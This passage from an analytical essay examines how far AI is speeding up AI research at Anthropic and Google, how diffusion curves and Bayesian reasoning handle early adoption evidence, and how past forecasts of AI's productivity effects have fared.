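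Kwa expects the company's overall progress to speed up by less than its researchers do, because research also needs computing power for experiments. He cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests estimating the overall speedup by raising the researchers' uplift to the power of 0.55. Kwa's uplift of 2.5 times then gives an overall speedup of about 1.7 times, and Rush's figures give about 1.3 times.

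### Whether Anthropic is improving its models faster

METR has since tested the pace of progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, including about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many capability tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

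METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, 0.72 of the extra 0.9 came from AI, and Anthropic would have moved at about 1.18 times its old pace without it. AI therefore made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18), which is close to what Kwa's estimate implies. The agreement is partly luck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, which suit AI better than deciding what to research.

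Companies have every reason to publish their customer numbers but good reason to hide how they get ahead of rivals, so public data will be poorest where strategic value is greatest. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

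### Google's different answer

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, although AI was writing most of Google's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

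AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet METR estimates that one has roughly doubled its pace, while the other reports no significant change. The share of code that AI writes is therefore nearly useless on its own for judging whether AI has sped up research. Like a survey asking workers whether they use AI for their job, it measures only use.

Google may be behind in reorganising its research, or its measure may be stricter. The company's own statements don't settle the question. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). A safety report and an interview about new products have different purposes, and AI can help with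 many parts of the work without making the whole process much faster. The report's figures deserve more weight because no measurement supports Kavukcuoglu's remark, but something could also have changed in the six weeks between the two.

Better measures would cover the whole research process. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated, and propose tracking how automation affects progress and people's ability to oversee the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run, lines of code, and scores on a capability index. The data on time use are especially valuable because Kwa's calculation depends on a time-use figure that he had to assume.

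How long any speed-up lasts will depend on whether AI can choose research directions, not just carry them out. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude for the next step. An AI judge that knew how each session ended preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's first results from a test of AI's ability to innovate are also negative.

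### Speed and lead

A faster pace is worth a lot to a developer only if its rivals do not match it. Suppose two companies are moving at the same old pace, and one is six months ahead. If the leader accelerates to 1.9 times that pace and the follower does not, after a year the leader is ahead by 1.4 years of old-pace progress. If both accelerate, the lead is still half a year of old-pace progress, but the follower can now make that much progress in about three months.

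Selling the model makes the second case more likely, because a rival's engineers can buy the same coding agent. Commercial demand spreads the advantage, as Horowitz argued about railways. A developer gains most from a model in the months when only its own staff can use it, and public user counts do not cover those months.

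## How much should forecasters discount early evidence?

Forecasters outside the AI companies have to work with public figures, and they usually forecast by fitting a curve to a few years of them. The standard curves rise slowly, then quickly, then level off at an adoption ceiling. A few early points are enough to draw a convincing curve, but they contain very little information about the ceiling, which is what forecasters most want to know.

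### Two standard curves

The logistic curve, which Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, follows from a simple rule about growth:

y′ = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level of use, y′ is how fast it is rising, k is the growth rate at the start, and L is the ceiling. Suppose k is 50% a year and L is 20% of work hours. Use then grows at 45% a year when it is 2% of hours, at 25% when it reaches 10%, and at 5% when it reaches 18%.

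The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a close relative in 1969, and forecasters of new products still use it. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review the many models that descend from it. Bass assumed that some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others because they see people using it:

F′ = (1 − F) × (p + q × F)

In the Bass curve, F is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, p is the strength of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. The number of adopters is F times m, the eventual number of users. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, about 4% of eventual users adopt in the first year and 23% within four years. New adoptions peak after about six years, when 46% have adopted. If p is zero, the curve is logistic.

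Both models use a fixed ceiling, but AI's ceiling probably isn't fixed, because better AI systems can be worth using for work that nobody gave to AI before.

### Seven points and two ceilings

Two forecasters could each draw a logistic curve through the same two time-savings figures that Bick and colleagues publish in the Harvard tracker, for the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. One might believe that savings will level off at 5% of hours, and the other at 30%.

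| Quarter | Tracker | Ceiling of 5% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.75% | 1.77% | 1.75% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16% | 2.03% | 2.02% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17% | 2.17% | 2.17% |
| Q3 2026 | 2.1% | 2.30% | 2.33% |
| Mid-2028 | | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Mid-2031 | | 4.4% | 7.9% |

Between the two end points, the curves are never more than 0.02 percentage points apart. The survey's estimate of time savings moves much more than that. It fell by 0.06 points in one quarter of 2025 and rose by 0.25 in the next. The two forecasters were about equally wrong about August 2026, so that wave doesn't help to choose between them either. The gap doesn't reach half a point, which the survey could probably detect, until 2028. By 2031 one forecaster expects nearly twice as much as the other.

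A forecaster with no opinion about the ceiling could let a computer choose the one that best fits the data, but the data hardly favour a low ceiling over a much higher one. The logistic curve that fits the seven quarters up to mid-2026 most closely has a ceiling of about 2.6%. Including August's 2.1% lowers the best ceiling to about 2.3%, barely above the latest figures, which would suggest that AI has almost reached its limit. But a curve with a 30% ceiling fits the same seven quarters almost as well, typically missing them by 0.07 points, compared with 0.06 for the best curve.

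### Why fitted ceilings sit near the latest figure

A growing technology approaches its ceiling only by growing more slowly, so the slowdown is the only clue to where the ceiling lies. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) rearranges the growth rule to show this:

L = y × k / (k − r)

Here r is the current growth rate. If growth started at 50% a year and has slowed to 45%, the ceiling is ten times the current level. If it has slowed to 40%, the ceiling is only five times the current level. A five-point error in the growth rate, which is small for a quarterly survey, can therefore double or halve the forecast. Until growth slows, the formula gives no ceiling.

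Estimates from early data tend to put the ceiling on adoption too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, repeatedly fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later data each time. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. The same drift appeared when they simulated products that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise. The estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the strength of imitation 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, the series was shorter or adoption was further from its ceiling, and making the model more flexible made the drift worse.

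Forecasters would have to wait a long time to avoid this. Mitra (2019), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovative Products Using the Bass Model*, cites Srinivasan and Mason (1986), *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, for the finding that estimates become stable only when the data include the peak in new adoptions. In the Bass example above, the peak comes when almost half of eventual users have adopted. Mitra also mentions a recommended minimum of eight years of annual data. The Bangladeshi phone company Grameenphone took off in year nine and peaked in year ten, so there was little left to forecast by the time anyone could have fitted the curve reliably.

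The bias does not always push the estimated ceiling down. Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that estimates can drift in either direction as data arrive, depending on whether the true curve is lopsided towards its early or late years. Better fitting methods help a little. Langrené and colleagues describe a study in which a method that searches many combinations of p, q and m did better than its rivals when only pre-peak data were available.

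No method can recover information that the early data lack, however. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-shaped curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical at first, so a forecaster could not tell them apart even with perfect early data. The paper also simulates two epidemics, each in a population made up of a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods were quite different in the two simulations, yet case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Adoption data have a similar weakness if early adopters behave differently from everyone else. If AI's early adopters are mostly software developers, four years of their enthusiasm may be little help in predicting whether nurses or shop managers will adopt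 it.

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a curve of this family to forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but world production was still rising after 2000. In July 2020 researchers using a logistic model forecast that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

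Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of a ceiling drift towards twice the current level, and advise treating them as lower bounds. The handbook *Forecasting* (2020) similarly advises fitting the curve in several ways and keeping the highest ceiling. Both rules correct a real bias, but they make it almost impossible to conclude that a technology has peaked. A forecaster applying them to the Segway in 2003 would have predicted growth from sales of 6,000. The low ceiling from the tracker's data could be right. Time savings have been flat for three quarters, as they would be if AI had reached most of the work that today's users want to give it.

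### Borrowing from earlier technologies

A better remedy is to use information from outside the series. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the early part of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Without knowing the growth rate, they estimated the ceiling at 0.88 on average over 500 attempts. With the growth rate given, the average was 1.04.

Earlier products can supply such information. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, treat a new product as one more draw from a large family of past products, including very different ones. Before launch, the forecast comes entirely from the family. As sales figures arrive, the product's own record counts for more. In the simplest version of this idea, the weight on the product's own data is

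w = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of ceilings across past products and E is the error variance of the new product's fitted ceiling.

Suppose that earlier office technologies levelled off at 70% of workers on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that a curve fitted to AI's first years gives a ceiling of 45%, with a standard error of 30 points. The weight on the fitted curve is then w = 225 / (225 + 900) = 20%, and the combined forecast is 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 70 = 65%. If the fit still gives 45% a few years later, but the standard error has fallen to 7.5 points, w rises to 80% and the forecast falls to 50%. The forecaster discounts the early evidence by four fifths and the later evidence by one fifth, although both estimates are 45%.

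In the first years, a forecast depends heavily on which family of past products it is based on. If the family includes products that failed as well as electricity and the computer, the average ceiling is much lower and the ceilings vary much more, so forecasters give the new product's own data more weight sooner.

### How far a weak result should move a belief

Many disputes about AI concern a simpler question than the exact ceiling, namely whether AI will prove highly valuable at all. Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how much to change her mind:

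odds after = odds before × P(result if highly valuable) / P(result if not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A result that is about equally common in both kinds of world has a ratio near 1, so it should barely change anyone's mind, however disappointing it is.

Suppose "highly valuable" means that AI eventually adds at least 10% to output, and a forecaster thinks this is 50% likely (odds of 1). Four years after ChatGPT, the productivity figures contain no clear sign of AI. She thinks there was an 80% chance of this if AI will prove highly valuable and a 95% chance if it won't. Multiplying her odds by the ratio of these chances, 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, lowers her probability from 50% to 46%. If she had put the first chance at 30% instead of 80%, the ratio would be 0.32 and her probability would fall to 24%.

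Optimists and sceptics therefore disagree largely about whether the first input is nearer 80% or 30%. Steam power, electricity and information technology all took a long time to raise national productivity, so the record is three slow starts out of three. Three cases are too few to justify a figure of 100%. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary slow start and one imaginary fast start, which gives a rough estimate of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

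There are good reasons to go lower. Economists study these three partly because their delays were so striking, and a technology that paid off quickly might have drawn less attention. Factories near hydroelectric plants, where power was cheap, gained from electricity within about ten years, and AI is already cheap for almost everyone. Someone persuaded by this might choose 50%, which lowers the belief to about 34%. The 95% is easier to defend, because a technology that never matters will seem to raise productivity only in the rare case that growth is strong for unrelated reasons. The growth of about 2.7% in American productivity in 2025 may turn out to be such a case.

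The same inputs determine how much a strong early result should count. If weak figures appear in 80% of the worlds where AI becomes highly valuable and 95% of the others, strong figures appear in 20% and 5%. A strong result is then four times as likely in the highly valuable worlds, and seeing one would raise a forecaster's belief that AI will be highly valuable from 50% to 80%. A forecaster who says that weak figures so far are no evidence at all must also say that strong ones would have been no evidence. Few of the people who explained away the weak figures of 2023 and 2024 also ignored the strong figure in 2025.

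Several weak results may also count as little more than one. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity, Danish pay records show no effect on earnings, and the national figures are ambiguous. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and they were independent, together they would lower a 50% belief to 37%. But all three would be likely if AI saved about 2% of work hours and workers kept some of that time. Once a forecaster knows one result, the other two add little, so her belief should stay much closer to the 46% that one result would justify.

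### Year three and year ten

A weak result becomes stronger evidence against a technology's high value over time, because fewer highly valuable technologies would still be producing one. In the Goldman Sachs comparison of industries, computers produced clear gains after eight years. If AI is similar, perhaps only 30% of the scenarios in which it is highly valuable would still have weak figures in year ten. A weak result would then lower a 50% belief that AI is highly valuable to 24%, compared with 46% after four years.

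Starting from 46%, the forecaster should update on how often a valuable technology that was weak in year four is still weak in year ten. That is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%, which brings her to 24% again. Applying the year-ten ratio on top of the earlier one would count the first four weak years twice.

A forecaster who compares AI to electricity instead of computers would change her forecast less in response to early evidence, because American factory productivity was still growing slowly in 1919, more than 30 years after the first factory motors. The starting date matters too. Counting from ChatGPT, AI is at the end of its fourth year, but the coding agents that now account for much of the spending are far newer. It may be fair to restart the count for a new kind of tool, but a forecaster who restarts it for every new model will never reach year ten, so she should choose the date and the test in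 advance. For example, she could decide now to halve her odds if time savings are still below 3% at the end of 2032.

### Which early figures separate the outcomes

The best early indicators are those that would differ most depending on whether AI goes on to transform output or remains an ordinary useful tool. AI is too new for anyone to have tested its indicators against long-run results, so the following ranking rests on reasoning. From most to least useful at this stage, the indicators are depth of use, willingness to pay, voluntary repeat use, retention by cohort and spending on reorganisation.

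| Indicator | A good reading | AI's reading so far |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of use | The same people use AI for a growing share of their work | Average weekly hours per work user flat from late 2024 to May 2026 |
| Willingness to pay | Buyers renew at full price from their own budgets | AI revenue rising steeply, partly through padding |
| Unforced repeat use | People return for the same task without a quota | Copilot trial settled at about 37% of licence holders a week |
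| Retention by cohort | People who joined in one month are still there years later | Strong among users in general |
| Spending on reorganisation | Firms pay to redesign jobs, not just for licences | Low |

Depth comes first because output cannot rise much without it. In spring 2026 workers did AI-assisted work about 1.35 times as fast as they could have without AI. At that speed-up, workers would have to use AI in about 29% of their hours to save 10% of work hours, and the tracker's highest figure is 6.3%. People would rarely use an ordinary useful tool that much. Rising depth is therefore a strong sign, especially within a fixed group of users, where newcomers cannot change the average.

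Willingness to pay comes next, because buyers lose money if they are wrong. It is less reliable when managers spend the company's money to follow a fashion or when AI companies charge less than their costs. Quotas don't distort repeat use that is voluntary. At the Chinese medical-device company, only 14.8% of staff tried the assistant before the company ordered them to, and that figure is more useful to a forecaster than the usage logs from after the order.

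Retention matters most for a young product, because it separates fads from everything else. Langrené and colleagues note that researchers can add to the Bass model a rate μ at which users give up. If nearly all adoption comes from imitation, at rate q, use then settles at a share 1 − μ/q of the potential market. With q at 0.4, a product that loses 10% of its users a year settles at 75%, and one that loses 20% at 50%. But a calendar app can also keep its users for years without transforming the economy. AI has already passed the retention test, so further evidence of retention adds little.

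To illustrate the difference with invented probabilities, suppose retention is good in 95% of highly valuable worlds and 70% of modest ones, while depth is growing fast by year four in 50% of highly valuable worlds and 5% of modest ones.

| Result in year four | 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|
| Good retention | 58% |
| Poor retention | 14% |
| Fast-growing depth | 91% |
| Flat depth | 34% |

Good retention is only mildly encouraging, though poor retention would be very bad news. The tracker recorded roughly flat depth up to May 2026, which is moderately bad news, whereas growing depth would be very good news.

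Spending on reorganisation ranks last for now because, as with computers, it is low this early in nearly every scenario. Its rank should rise with time. If firms are still buying licences without redesigning any jobs in 2032, that will be much stronger evidence against a large effect than it is today.

### What people would accept to give AI up

Payments alone miss some of AI's value because most people use it for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure its value to American consumers directly. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much the tools are worth to people.

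| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value to users per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Companies earned far less than the $172 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare that figure with an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025, about one-twelfth as much. They note that such gaps are normal, since the economist William Nordhaus found that innovators captured only about 3% of the social return on major advances in the second half of the 20th century.

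The average is fragile, though. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. If each counts as $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may depend on AI for their living, but others may have clicked without reading or disliked the idea of the trade. If half of them did not mean it, the average would drop by up to $30. On the other hand, the $500 cap understates the value for anyone who would have demanded more. The offers were also hypothetical, and people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

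The median is more robust. In March 2026, half of all users would have given up every AI tool for a month for less than the price of a cheap lunch. Most of the $172 billion belongs to a minority of users, as do most of the time savings at work in the Northeastern survey. A forecaster who looks only at the $172 billion would miss this.

The change over time is the most useful part of the study, because the question's weaknesses were probably similar in both waves. The median more than tripled in eight months, and it was only $0.52 in a smaller survey in December 2024. Late adopters usually value a technology less, so the arrival of new users may have hidden a larger rise among existing ones. Novelty, however, would have raised the median. Frequency of use was the best predictor of how much people valued AI. The median value was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent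 ones, which is another reason to rank depth first.

Like the time AI saves at home, most of this value makes people better off without adding to GDP, so a forecaster of economic output should use the payments instead.

### Acemoglu's small forecast

Forecasts from 2023 to 2025 are now old enough for a first check. The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which forecast that AI would raise TFP by no more than about 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied four numbers:

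- AI could affect about 20% of work tasks
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI in about 23% of those within ten years
- AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27%
- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.66%.

In the tracker's spring 2026 figures, tasks that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.5 without it. That is a saving of 26%, so Acemoglu's input of 27% per task looks almost exactly right. But these tasks made up about 8.3% of all work after two years, already more than the 4.6% (0.20 × 0.23) he projected after ten. Even with August's lower figures, the share is about 7%.

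The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company typically has to pay for a system built for one job, such as checking the quality of bread. Companies can use chatbots without that investment. His estimate went wrong where it relied on early evidence about this different and more expensive kind of AI. The parts based on experiments with the kind people went on to use held up.

The forecast could still come true. By Bick and colleagues' conversion, the time savings in the tracker would raise output by about 1.7% if workers spent all the saved time producing more. If they spend less than two fifths of it that way, the gain so far is below 0.66%. But for the forecast to hold, savings would also have to stop growing until 2034, which is hard to believe when the best models have improved so much in the past year.

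### The optimists of the same period

Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, assuming it could automate about a quarter of work. The tracker's potential gain of 1.7% built up over almost four years, which is less than half a point a year. But Goldman's ten years begin only after widespread adoption, for which it gave no date, so supporters can say that the decade has not started.

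In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published inputs into Acemoglu's formula. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68, about what Acemoglu had expected over ten years. The whole difference came from which early studies each chose to use. The tracker's potential gain rose from 1.1% in late 2024 to 1.7% in mid-2026, or about 0.4 points a year. If half the saved time became output, the gain was 0.2 points a year, three times Acemoglu's forecast and less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's.

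### Forecasts of use

People who forecast AI use have done better so far. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist 4% of American work hours that year, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market based on one of the panel's questions. Members of the public expected 10% in 2030.

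The 4% was probably too low, as the tracker had reached 6.3% by May 2026. The path towards 8% now looks reasonable, although the August figure of 5.3% would have to rise by half to reach it. Starting from 5.3%, use would have to grow by about 33% a year to reach the experts' 18% by the end of 2030, and by about 16% a year to reach the public's 10%. A logistic curve through the experts' three medians has a ceiling of about 37% of work hours, so they were not expecting use to level off soon.

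This success may be partly luck. In the year after most of these forecasts, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. An expert who had known that in advance would probably have forecast much more use than the tracker found. The market's traders were far less certain than the median suggests. They gave a 15% chance that the 2030 figure would be below 10%, and a 20% chance that it would fall outside the listed ranges, which ended at 50%. Only a handful of people had traded, so their probabilities deserve little weight on their own.

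Executives are another source of forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues distrust extrapolation for AI because conditions change too quickly, and they argue that executives know their own part of the economy better than any outside forecaster. But like the fitted curves, the executives' forecast was close to the latest figure. They expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75% in three years.

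In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy" because, by its estimate from Census Bureau data, the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. But according to Allen, the Bureau's adoption rate for firms had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, and workers' use of generative AI grew fastest in the last quarter he examined. Over the following year Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold. The article was wrong about demand, though it would have served reasonably well as a warning about productivity.

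Forecasters could make the same mistake with the tracker's dip in August 2026. They can avoid it by putting the same question to a panel again, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AI's long-run effect on society in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Unlike Goldman's forecast, the institute's question about work hours also specifies the years and the kind of study that will settle it, so anyone will be able to check the 8% by early 2028.
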